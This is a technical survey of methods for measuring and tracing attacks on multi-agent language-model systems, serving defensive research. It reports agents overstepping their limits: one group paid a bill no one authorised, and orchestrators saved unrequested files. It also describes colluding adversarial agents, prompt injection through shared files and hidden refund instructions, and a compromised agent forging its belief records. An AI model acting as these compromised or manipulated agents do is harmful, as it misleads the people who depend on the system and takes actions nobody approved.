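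McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether answers changed more often in one direction than the other. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), whose experiments include Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models, applies a version of the test to debates about medical questions. Equal numbers of teams started with right and wrong answers. During the debates, 40 teams went from right to wrong and 8 went from wrong to right. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is less than one in 100,000. These counts compare teams before and after a debate, so an evaluator would still need debates without an attacker to know how much of the change the attack caused.

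### Controls in published studies

*The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a subagent that tries to get its supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its role. The paper provides an unusually clear control by also applying its test of success to clean runs, where the test found a "successful attack" in 0.29 to 1.61 percent of cases. Under attack, the average rate across several kinds of attack was at least 28 percent for each of six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. The control matters most for the weakest attacks. Two of the six kinds succeeded only 1 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is no more than the test finds when nobody is attacking.

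Other studies compare attacked and attack-free runs for part of their data. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) ran 60 web-agent test cases three times each without an attack, under the same settings as the attacked runs. One of the two failure rates it measured was 16 to 27 points higher under attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports that the coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, completed 31.7 percent of 60 attacked tasks, compared with 50.0 percent for the same mix of tasks without an attack.

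The SkillSafetyBench results also show why failure and attack success need separate measurements. Codex failed 41 of the 60 attacked tasks, but the attacker reached its goal in 23 runs, and Codex still completed its own task in 8 of those. Counting every failure as a successful attack would therefore have wrongly included 26 runs and missed 8.

To test whether any extra text would have had the same effect as the attack, an evaluator needs a sham attack, a harmless change that resembles the real one in length, format and position. A second clean run cannot test this. A good sham is hard to make. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a planned experiment of 680 runs, with clean, attacked and sham versions, that the researchers stopped before launch. Every sham was a 202-character maintenance note, while some of the attacks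 were notes of 224 to 256 characters with different tags and others added no text. Any difference between the attacked and sham runs might therefore have come from the format.

### Outvoting and persuasion in MADBench

Liu and colleagues combined MADBench's 356 tasks with six families of attack to make 3,958 test cases. The tasks include factual questions, multi-step puzzles, and office, travel and banking jobs. By default, five agents answer, read one another's answers and revise once. A separate agent, the orchestrator, runs the debate, then reads the final answers and decides. All the agents, including the orchestrator, used GPT-4o unless stated otherwise.

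To see whether a debate weakens an attack or strengthens it, Liu and colleagues calculate an amplification factor:

(attack's rate of success against the group) / (its rate against a single agent).

When Liu and colleagues planted false documents in the databases of three of the five agents, the group got 60 percent of the counted factual questions wrong. The amplification factor was 0.74, so a single agent with the same documents got about 82 percent wrong. A factor below 1 does not prove that discussion helped, because two of the five agents had clean databases and an exposure-matched baseline might have done as well without debate. Some of the factors also come from only one or two tasks, and Liu and colleagues warn that these are noise.

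Attacks through a shared file in the office, travel and banking jobs usually affected the group more than a single agent, with a factor above 1 in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one banking job, the user asked only for a change of address. The attacker's text asked the agents to read another file, a genuine bill. A single agent read the bill and changed only the address. In the group, two agents suggested paying the bill, and after one round of debate all five did, so the orchestrator sent the money. The attacker never asked for a payment. The attack caused the agents to open the file, but the decision to pay came from an honest misunderstanding that the others copied. This is a single pair of runs, so chance could explain the difference between the group and the single agent.

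The strongest attack by ordinary members of the group used three compromised agents that all argued for the same wrong answer. It changed the group's answer from right to wrong on 15 of the 53 counted factual questions, or 28.30 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 18 to 42 percent).

MADBench has no second clean run, but another of its experiments can roughly substitute for one. When the three compromised agents had other aims, such as getting the group to open a forbidden file, the group's answer became wrong on only one or two of the counted questions (1.89 to 3.77 percent). Chance therefore probably accounts for very few of the 15.

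Only 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate. This percentage counts individual agents and the earlier one counts group answers, but the gap is large enough to show that the attackers, which made up three-fifths of the group from the start, mostly succeeded without changing an honest agent's answer.

Outvoting explains only part of the attackers' success. If the orchestrator had simply counted votes, three colluders out of five would have won every time, but it resisted them on about 72 percent of the questions. In one test with false documents, three agents named the wrong physicist as a Nobel laureate and two named the right one. The orchestrator chose the minority's answer because the majority's claims lacked reliable sources. Attackers could also succeed without a majority. One compromised agent changed 14.81 percent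 of the answers, and two changed 16.98 percent. Three compromised agents that each chose a wrong answer independently changed only 11.32 percent, so agreement among the attackers also mattered.

Attackers can also make honest agents doubt a correct answer without persuading them of a false one. In a debate about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents first answered *Avatar*, which was correct. After reading the colluders' reports, they became unsure, though neither adopted the colluders' answer. The orchestrator then gave the false answer and cited the agreement of the other three. An investigator who looks only for agents that switched to the attacker's answer would miss this effect.

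Removing the attackers may be enough to restore the group if the honest agents have kept their correct answers, but any honest agents who were misled would still spread the false answer. An investigator therefore needs each agent's first and last answers as well as the group's decision.

Newer models did much better against the three colluders. Under attack, 6.90 percent of the counted answers changed with GPT-5 and 3.28 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure is two questions out of 61, about the same rate as in GPT-4o groups when the attackers weren't trying to change the answer. Without a second clean run of GPT-6 Astra, we can't tell whether the attack had any effect on its answers.

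The rate of unauthorised actions in MADBench is harder to interpret, because it counts every attacked run that contains one, whatever happened in the clean run. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o under the same attack and 7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these actions were unrelated to the attacker's instructions. In two GPT-4o runs, for instance, the orchestrator saved a file that neither the user nor the attacker had requested. The clean run of that task contained no such action, but an evaluator would need many clean runs to know how often the orchestrator does this without an attack.

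### A measure that hides the attacker

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) examines how one member of a group changes the behaviour of the others. It compares three panels of three agents on 262 hard mathematics problems. The first panel had three honest agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. The second replaced one of them with an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The third was the same as the second, except that the gpt-oss-120b agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. Each panel did every problem three times, and each time the agents gave first answers and then revised them four times.

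The main measure is the harmful revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. It covers the honest agents' first revision, when the only new information was what the other agents had just said. The table gives this rate and other results for the honest Llama agents.

| Panel | Answers changed at first revision | Changed answers that ended up wrong | Harmful revisions per 100 answers | Right at the start | Right at the end |
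|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0 | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| Two Llama agents and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8 | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama agents and an adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8 | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The harmful revision rate was 89 percent in the honest Llama panel and 90 percent in the panel with an adversary. But the honest agents finished with only 22 percent of their answers right when an adversary was present, compared with 42 percent in the honest panel. The harmful revision rate doesn't reflect this drop because it was saturated, meaning it was already close to its maximum of 100 percent without an attacker.

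The share of revisions that are harmful also doesn't reflect how often agents change their answers. Without the adversary, the Llama agents changed about 12 of every 100 answers, and 11 of the new answers were wrong. With the adversary, they changed about 44, and 40 were wrong. The number of harmful revisions nearly quadrupled, but their share of all revisions barely changed.

To avoid this problem, Nilayam and colleagues also use a flip rate. Of the problems that all the honest agents got right at first, this is the share on which at least one of those agents ends up wrong. In a second set of panels, the adversary ran on the same model as the honest agents. With Llama-3.1-70B, the harmful revision rate was slightly lower with the adversary than without it (87.2 versus 89.1 percent), but the flip rate was much higher (30.8 versus 13.6 percent). The flip rate had room to rise because agents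 in honest groups usually kept their right answers. Those groups still lost 13.6 percent of these problems, so the attacker accounts for about 17 of the 30.8 points.

The contrast was also clear for GPT-4.1 on science questions, where adding an adversary raised the flip rate from 0.4 to 7.3 percent but the harmful revision rate only from 60.9 to 64.4 percent. On the mathematics problems, however, an adversary running on GPT-4.1 barely changed either measure. The flip rate was 8.7 percent without it and 9.1 percent with it.

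The GPT-4.1 mathematics results illustrate why evaluators should count changes in both directions. Nilayam and colleagues matched each honest agent's final answer in the clean panel with its answer in the attacked panel. In 78 cases the clean answer was right and the attacked one wrong, and in another 78 the reverse was true. Both panels finished with 1,173 right answers. If evaluators calculated a paired success rate using only the answers that were right in the clean panel, they would credit the attacker with 78/1,173, or 6.6 percent, even though the total had not changed.

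Nilayam and colleagues suggest that two real effects cancelled out, with the adversary keeping the group on a wrong answer in some debates and stopping honest agents from talking themselves out of a right one in others. Ordinary variation between runs would produce the same symmetry. Comparing the three clean repetitions with one another would help show which explanation is right, because it would measure how many answers change without an adversary.

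They also varied the quality of the adversary's argument, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found no consistent trend. They take this to suggest that the presence of a confidently wrong agent matters more than its reasoning. But they ran this test on GPT-4.1 with the mathematics problems, where the adversary had made almost no net difference, so the result is weak evidence about how persuasive arguments affect a group.

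An honest agent from another model family could protect a group that already contained an adversary. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, the flip rate fell from 30.8 to 6.1 percent. Some of that improvement may reflect gpt-oss-120b's own resistance, because it was now one of the two honest agents counted.

### The break-even probability

Someone adding an agent to a group may not know whether it is honest. Let *q* be the probability that it is adversarial. An honest newcomer lowers the harmful revision rate by an amount that Nilayam and colleagues call the bonus, and an adversarial one raises it by the penalty. Adding the agent lowers the expected rate as long as (1 − *q*) × bonus is greater than *q* × penalty. The break-even probability is therefore

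*q*\* = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

For Llama-3.1-70B, the bonus was 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points and the penalty was 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points, so *q*\* is 98.4 percent. Taken literally, this means the group should accept a newcomer that is almost certainly an attacker. The figure is so high because the measure is saturated and misses most of the penalty.

Measured by final accuracy, the break-even probability is very different, at 59 percent. An honest newcomer raised the other agents' accuracy from 41.8 to 71.1 percent, a bonus of 29.3 points, and an adversarial one lowered it to 21.8 percent, a penalty of 20.0 points. The table shows the same calculation for the other two settings.

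| Honest agents and task | Newcomer | Break-even, by harmful revision rate | Break-even, by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | 87.6% | 96% |
| A 1-billion-parameter Llama, school arithmetic | A 2-billion-parameter Gemma | 76.5% | 34% |

Both calculations give equal weight to gaining a right answer and losing one. Nilayam and colleagues point out that the threshold should be lower where a new error does more harm than a correction does good. All the models they tested are now old, and they did not test attackers that collude or adapt, so the percentages are more useful for illustrating the method than as guidance for a current system.

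### One stubborn agent's pull on the group

The experiments so far measure an attacker's effect after the fact. A model of how agents change their opinions could predict it from the attacker's position. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to debates among language models. It extends the repeated averaging described earlier by giving each agent a lasting attachment to its starting belief. If *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s starting belief, its belief in the next round is

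*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γ) [α*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − α) Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)].

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, α is the weight it gives to its current belief, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that agent *j* receives. In the long run, each belief settles at a mixture of the agent's starting belief and its peers' final beliefs. The weight on the peers is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)].

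If γ is zero for all the honest agents, they all end up adopting a completely stubborn agent's position, as in the database example. If they have some stubbornness, that agent determines only a share of the final result. Abedini and colleagues derive that share for an attacker at the hub of a star, at the edge of a star, and in a network where every agent reads every other agent.

For example, suppose six agents have a ψ of 0.5 and give equal attention to everyone they read. The first two columns of figures below show how much of the group's final average belief comes from one agent's starting belief. The last column gives the average attack success rate that Abedini and colleagues observed in groups of six.

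| Agent's position | Share if it is as open as the others | Share if it never changes its mind | Observed attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 39% | 58% | 65% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 17% | 31% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 12% | 23% | 24% |

The last two columns measure different things, and their numbers are similar partly because ψ was set to 0.5. The model's main prediction is the order of the positions, which held in the experiments. The model also separates the effect of position from that of stubbornness. In this example, an ordinary honest hub supplies 39 percent of the result, and refusing to listen adds another 19 points. Abedini and colleagues note that honest agents can be stubborn too.

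The experiments tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing software tools. Attack success was measured by counting the honest agents that went from right to wrong under attack, using only questions that all the honest agents got right by the end of a clean run. Requiring every honest agent to be right removes many questions on which the group is unreliable, so chance should have less effect than in a test that requires only one right group answer. Chance still has some effect, and the requirement also excludes harder questions, on which an attacker might do best.

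The model explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs over ten rounds. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still explained 77 to 97 percent. These figures are less impressive than they look because beliefs often change little from one round to the next, so a forecast of no change could also score well.

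Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, used a harder test, measuring how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts the changes themselves. They had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms, using Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. On held-out runs, the model explained only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in the changes. In some honest runs, the group's confidence in the right answer rose above any agent's starting confidence. The model cannot produce this, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

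Pokharel and Dantu add a hidden belief that keeps pulling each agent towards it, whatever the agent said at first. This raised the figure to 44 percent for Llama-3.1-70B but did not help on average for the other two models. A group becoming more confident than any of its members is therefore not evidence of an attack. Nor should an evaluator use the Friedkin–Johnsen model to decide which changes of belief are possible for honest agents.

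Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* that the fitted values also depend on the question. An agent may be stubborn on one subject and easy to sway on another, and its influence is related to how confident it is and how confident it seems to others. To tell whether an agent has more influence than usual, an evaluator should therefore estimate its normal influence from clean runs on the same kind of question.

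## Tracing a false claim to its origin

Comparing attacked runs with clean ones measures an attacker's average effect. When a single run has gone wrong, an investigator also needs to trace the false claim back through the records to where it entered the group.

### From the claim to its first appearance

The investigator first states the claim precisely enough to check on its own. In the Larch pipeline, that means "the project requires Larch 2", not "the planner got the dependencies wrong". Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false claim. A factuality error contradicts the facts, while a faithfulness error contradicts what the agent had in front of it or has no support there. In the honest Larch run, the planner makes both errors, because the table it read listed Larch 3 for the current release. The coder makes only a factuality error, because the planner's message supports its claim.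 The investigator therefore looks for the first agent that was unfaithful to what it had read. If every agent was faithful, the claim came from a source outside the group.

The next decision is what counts as adopting the claim. By the tests given earlier, an agent adopts a claim if it states the claim or relies on it, so searching for the words "Larch 2" is not enough. This decision can change the result, because a trace that counts only explicit statements will skip an agent that relied on the claim before anyone stated it.

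The investigator then builds a graph with an arrow from each message, file or memory entry to every step that had it in its context. An agent may not use every message in its context, so *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model add arrows wherever a later step seems to use something from an earlier one.

To find where a claim first appeared, the investigator follows the arrows back from the final error and checks each step for the claim. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a group of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table from step 12 correctly had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and used the eleventh film instead. The error therefore began at step 16, although the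 arrows lead back to step 12.

A false claim can have more than one origin, so the earliest timestamp may not identify them all. If two agents make the same claim and no path of arrows connects them, they probably made a shared error, and correcting one will not correct the other.

### Rerunning from the suspected origin

The last stage is to rerun the group from that point with the claim removed or corrected. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) describes an automated version in which one agent extracts the claims from each step, another replaces false ones with corrections, and the run continues from there. A set of false claims counts as the root cause only if correcting it changes the final answer from wrong to right.

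Deleting a claim and correcting it test different things. Suppose the coder's model tends to choose Larch 2 when nobody specifies a version. Correcting the planner's claim would fix the program, but deleting it would not. In that case, the planner's mistake was enough to cause the failure, but the program would probably have failed even without it.

One successful rerun proves little, because language models vary from run to run. Suppose ten reruns with the claim left in place produce three good programs, and ten with the claim corrected produce nine. If the correction made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur only about once in 100 times. With only one rerun of each kind, chance could easily explain a better result after the correction.

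*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns steps without supplying a correction. The software keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and lets the run continue. It does this many times for each step. For example, suppose the planner lists the project's files and then reads the table, where it picks the wrong row 30 percent of the time. The coder always follows the planner. Repeating the file listing lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent, but only because the planner then reads the table again. Repeating the table reading also lowers the rate to 30 percent, and repeating the coder's step leaves it at 100 percent. Shah chooses the latest step at which repetition still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the table reading.

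This rule identifies the last chance to save the run, which may come after the origin, so it shows where better checking might have helped. If the reviewer would open the documentation in one rerun out of five, repeating the reviewer's step would lower the failure rate to 80 percent. With enough reruns, Shah's rule would then select the reviewer's step. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right, which suits a search for the origin.

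Some failures need two mistakes, as when the program's security hole required both the planner's misreading and the reviewer's failure to check. If an investigator corrects one mistake at a time, each appears fully responsible, because correcting either one prevents the failure. Shah divides responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the mistakes one by one in every possible order and averages how much each raises the chance of failure. When two mistakes do harm only together, the one added second accounts for the whole increase. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets half the responsibility. In an artificial test with a known answer, Shah's software assigned two such steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples like this one.

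Reruns also have practical limits. A rerun may come out differently even when nothing has been changed, so Shah measures how often an unchanged rerun reproduces the original action. Tools that make payments or send messages need harmless substitutes during a rerun, and these may behave differently from the real tools.

### Why a growth curve does not reveal intent

An investigator who can follow a claim through several runs can also measure how quickly it spreads. In Xie and colleagues' model, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim at round *t*, and

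*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − Π (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads four others that all hold the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84 percent.

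While few agents hold the claim, the expected number grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the size of the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. A small error should therefore grow if

βρ > δ.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials on each network. The spectral radii in the table follow from their descriptions of the networks.

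| Network | β | δ | ρ | βρ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | Depends on the links | – | 82% |

The growth condition fails for the one-way chain, where the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents. No route in the chain leads back to an earlier agent, so its spectral radius is zero, as in any network without loops. According to the condition, an error should not grow there, however readily the agents accept it. In another experiment, a planted error reached 89 percent of agents in a pipeline built with LangChain and 100 percent in one built with MetaGPT, two common tools for building agent systems.

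Xie and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and they check the threshold only on a star and a network in which everyone reads everyone. The full equation does allow an error to pass down a chain. The condition fails because the spectral radius describes growth that continues from round to round, whereas a claim in a chain needs to pass each link only once. For a pipeline, it makes more sense to multiply the probabilities that the claim passes each link. With a β of 0.92, a claim has a 0.92⁴, or about 72 percent, chance of passing four links at the first attempt, and later rounds give it further chances.

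The model's close fit to the data supports it only modestly, because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to four points on each curve. Even a perfect fit would not show whether a claim was an honest error or an attack, since the same equation describes both. When they fitted it to real attacks on an AutoGen group in which every agent reads every other, β was 0.363, almost the same as the 0.37 for the harmless codeword. Under the same attacks, β differed far more in two star-shaped systems, at 0.22 and 0.47.

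The experiments on honest mistakes do not show how errors spread naturally over time either. Honest mistakes are too irregular to measure easily, so Xie and colleagues instead planted an out-of-date notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent or the coordinator. The notice reached every agent in five of the six systems they tested.

Very fast spread does not by itself show that an attacker worded the claim persuasively. In Xie and colleagues' attack tests, plain false claims rarely affected the final result, while claims presented as official policy did so in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six systems. But an honest administrator's outdated notice also looks official, and the claim that stood in for an honest mistake spread just as well.

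### A record of each claim's ancestry

Xie and colleagues also built software that records where claims come from as the agents work. It splits every message into small claims and stores each one in a "lineage graph" with its source, its time, and links to the claims that support or contradict it. The software lets through new claims that follow from confirmed ones, sends back those that contradict confirmed ones, and marks the rest as uncertain. Depending on its settings, it may check the uncertain claims against outside evidence.

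With this software, 89 to 94 percent of runs ended without the planted error in the final result, depending on how much checking it did. Blocking claims was essential to this result. In a test that removed one part of the software at a time, only 3.1 percent of runs ended without the error when the software checked claims but did not block them, about the same as the 2.2 percent with no protection.

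The same software can build a lineage graph from old logs, which would automate much of the tracing procedure. But the results measure how well the software stops errors, not how often the graph identifies the right origin. The graph can also contain mistakes, because the small language model that does the first check is sometimes wrong. On a set of claims labelled by people, 80 percent of the claims it classified as following from the evidence actually did. A false claim that gets past this check enters the confirmed record, and later claims can rely on it.

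### How often current methods find the right step

Researchers usually test tracing methods on failed runs in which the responsible agent and step are already known. The best-known test is the 2025 Who&When benchmark. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the benchmark has 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, both using GPT-4o. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original methods found the exact step in only 25.5 percent of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8 percent in the other.

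AgentHallu, published in January 2026, has 693 runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro found the responsible step in 41.1 percent of the wrong runs, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7 percent when it read the whole run at once and 42.7 percent when it judged one step at a time. Tool-use errors were the hardest to trace, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6 percent on them. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3 percent for runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent for runs of eleven or more.

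These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues left out runs on which four language models had already agreed. The task was also difficult for the human annotators, who initially agreed on the step 77.9 percent of the time and settled the other cases by discussion.

Newer models and methods do considerably better. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7 percent. When the same model simply read each run and named a step, it found the right agent in 62.5 percent of runs and the exact step in 17.9 percent, but it came within three steps in 68.5 percent. Even this simple method could save a lot of reading for an investigator who will check the nearby steps anyway.

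DeFA scored higher on text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger benchmark, where it found the agent at fault in 85.4 percent of them and the step in 80.3 percent. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators made its 12,326 failed runs by injecting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the right answer unusually certain, but the injected errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves.

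Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that they do differ. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier found 95 to 100 percent of the injected errors by judging each step separately, using only the words of the agent's reasoning. It could not compare steps, so the injected errors must have had recognisable wording. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a benchmark with both injected and natural errors. The table gives the percentage of errors each method located.

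| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier that reads a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

A method's score on planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it traces honest ones. Part of the difference could come from the subject matter, since every coding failure in the test was injected and most natural failures came from other kinds of task. It would also be a mistake to use these classifiers to detect attacks, because they learned to recognise how the benchmark makers inserted errors, and a real attacker would probably leave different signs.

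Many failures also have no well-defined single responsible step, according to several studies cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. In the Larch example, one annotator might choose the planner's misreading and another the reviewer's failure to check, both with good reason.

### Tracing during a run

The methods so far work on finished runs. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) traces attacks while the agents are still working. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of actions. When this influence grows and its main patterns become more closely linked, *CASPIAN* reports a possible cascade. It identifies the origin as the agent that had the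 most influence on others when the change began.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on groups of agents running on GPT-5.4. Among successful attacks, the software identified the right origin in 73 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark and the type of group. It confirmed a cascade 1.5 to 2.7 turns after the start, on average. It also tries to identify the agent that strengthened the cascade most and the one that did most to relay it. It got the origin and both of these agents right in only 33 to 51 percent of cases.

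An operator could use these results to decide which agent to pause first, but not to conclude that the agent is malicious. The paper's definition of a cascade attack includes "adversarial or erroneous influence", so an honest error cascade could also trigger the software. Every cascade in the accuracy test was an attack, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds the origin of an honest mistake. The rule for choosing the origin is also likely to favour hubs. An honest coordinator normally has more influence than the agents around it, and it may only be passing on something it read.

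### What to log

An investigator can trace a claim only through steps that someone recorded. To repeat a step, Shah needs the agent's full input, including its instructions, tool descriptions and complete message history. Venkatesh and colleagues also need records of memory and actions. With messages alone, their software detected 61 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false alarm rate, compared with 79 percent with all four kinds of record.

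| What to record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full context at every step, including its instructions | Work out who had read what, and compare each claim with the evidence behind it |
| Each output, with the model version and settings | Find the first appearance and repeat the step |
| Each tool call and result, with a copy of any page as it was at the time | Check whether the source already contained the claim |
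| Each read and write to shared memory, with its author and time | Follow a claim from one run to another |
| Changes to instructions, files and access rights | Find out who could have introduced the claim |

Even complete logs can omit the origin of a false claim. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not reveal their reasoning. The original mistake may occur in that hidden reasoning and become visible only in a later step.

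*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what each agent believes as well as what it writes. A belief here is a claim that an agent stores and acts on, and the term doesn't assume that language models believe things as people do. Each record would include the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and its vulnerability to manipulation. An investigator could then look up what changed an agent's belief and which source was responsible.

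In the Larch pipeline, the coder's record would cite the planner's message, and the reviewer's would cite the planner's list and the coder's file. Both records would lead back to the planner, so an investigator would see that all three agents relied on a single piece of evidence. Li and colleagues also propose that the system give less weight to agreement when its sources are not independent, and reject large changes of belief backed by little evidence.

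In 1,013 test cases involving deception, the prototype reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 67.9 to 8.2 percent and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks through tools and memory, agents without protection chose the attacker's tool 6.5 percent of the time, and the prototype stopped all of these attempts. None of these tests measured whether the belief records helped anyone find the origin of a false claim.

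Li and colleagues acknowledge that such an extra layer could be fragile and accumulate errors. A language model would fill in the records, so it might name the wrong evidence for a belief that the agent had really copied. A compromised agent might also be able to falsify its records. Operators would therefore still need the original logs, stored where the agents cannot edit them.

### What an origin proves

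Finding the origin shows where a claim entered the recorded part of the system. Both traces in the Larch example end at the planner, although one planner misread a table and the other followed an attacker's instructions. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to examine what the planner had read.

The location of a false claim's origin may provide a little evidence of whether it was an attack. An attacker can choose where to plant a claim and will probably prefer an influential agent, while honest mistakes can start anywhere. Suppose attackers plant 80 percent of their claims at the hub, and 40 percent of honest cascades start there. Tracing a claim to the hub would then double the odds of an attack, but an attack would still be unlikely if attacks are rare.

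A claim that first appears in an honest agent's message may still come from an attack. In Shah's main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund and issues it. Repeating the agent's steps identifies the decision as the cause, but the message led the agent to that decision. To test this, an investigator can remove the hidden instructions and rerun the agent. If it no longer issues the refund, the cause lies outside the agent.

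An attacker can cause a false claim without stating it. In the banking job described earlier, the attacker's text only asked the agents to read a bill, and the agents concluded that they should pay it. An investigator who looked for the first mention of a payment would stop at an honest agent. The investigator would find the attacker's role only by removing the attacker's text and running the job again.

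Conversely, a claim that starts in a document may be an ordinary error. If the Larch documentation gave the wrong version, correcting it and rerunning the pipeline would produce a good program whether a maintainer had forgotten to update the page or an attacker had changed it. To tell which had happened, the investigator would have to check the page's edit history and test the source itself.

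## Testing whether the source is mistaken or manipulating

Once investigators have traced a false claim to its source, which may be an agent, a tool or the author of a page, they can study how that source behaves. A manipulator might stick to a refuted claim, tell different agents different things, target influential agents or coordinate with other sources. Its errors might all favour one outcome, and its private reasoning might contradict its messages. Honest agents sometimes do all of these things too, so a sign is stronger evidence of manipulation if it is rare among honest agents.

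### Sticking to a refuted claim

A manipulator wants a particular outcome, so a refutation gives it no reason to stop. In *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one agent in a group kept arguing for an inferior option that was too plausible to refute easily. In groups directed by a coordinator and running on GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test fell from 57 to 43 percent. The agent defended its choice as safer or simpler, as a cautious honest agent might.

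Honest models can be stubborn as well. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures belief entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards an existing belief. The direction of a rational agent's next change of belief should be unpredictable from its current belief, because the agent would already have allowed for any change it could foresee. Debate reduced entrenchment compared with a single model reasoning step by step, and instructions to conform to a prior belief increased it sharply. An investigator should read a stubborn agent's instructions before suspecting an attack.

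Growing confidence is no better a sign. In the debates analysed in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 points when it was right.

### Different stories and influential targets

A manipulator can tell different agents different things, giving each the version it is most likely to accept, as long as the agents do not compare the messages they receive. There is little experimental evidence about this sign of manipulation in language models. Lee and colleagues include this behavior in their definition of an adversarial agent, but *Can AI Agents Agree?* required its hostile agents to send everyone the same message.

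An honest agent may contradict itself because its output is partly random, it learned something between two messages, or it shortened them differently. The investigator can measure the random part by giving clean copies of the agent the same context it had before each message. If 4 percent of the copies contradict themselves and a manipulator would do so 20 percent of the time, a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of manipulation.

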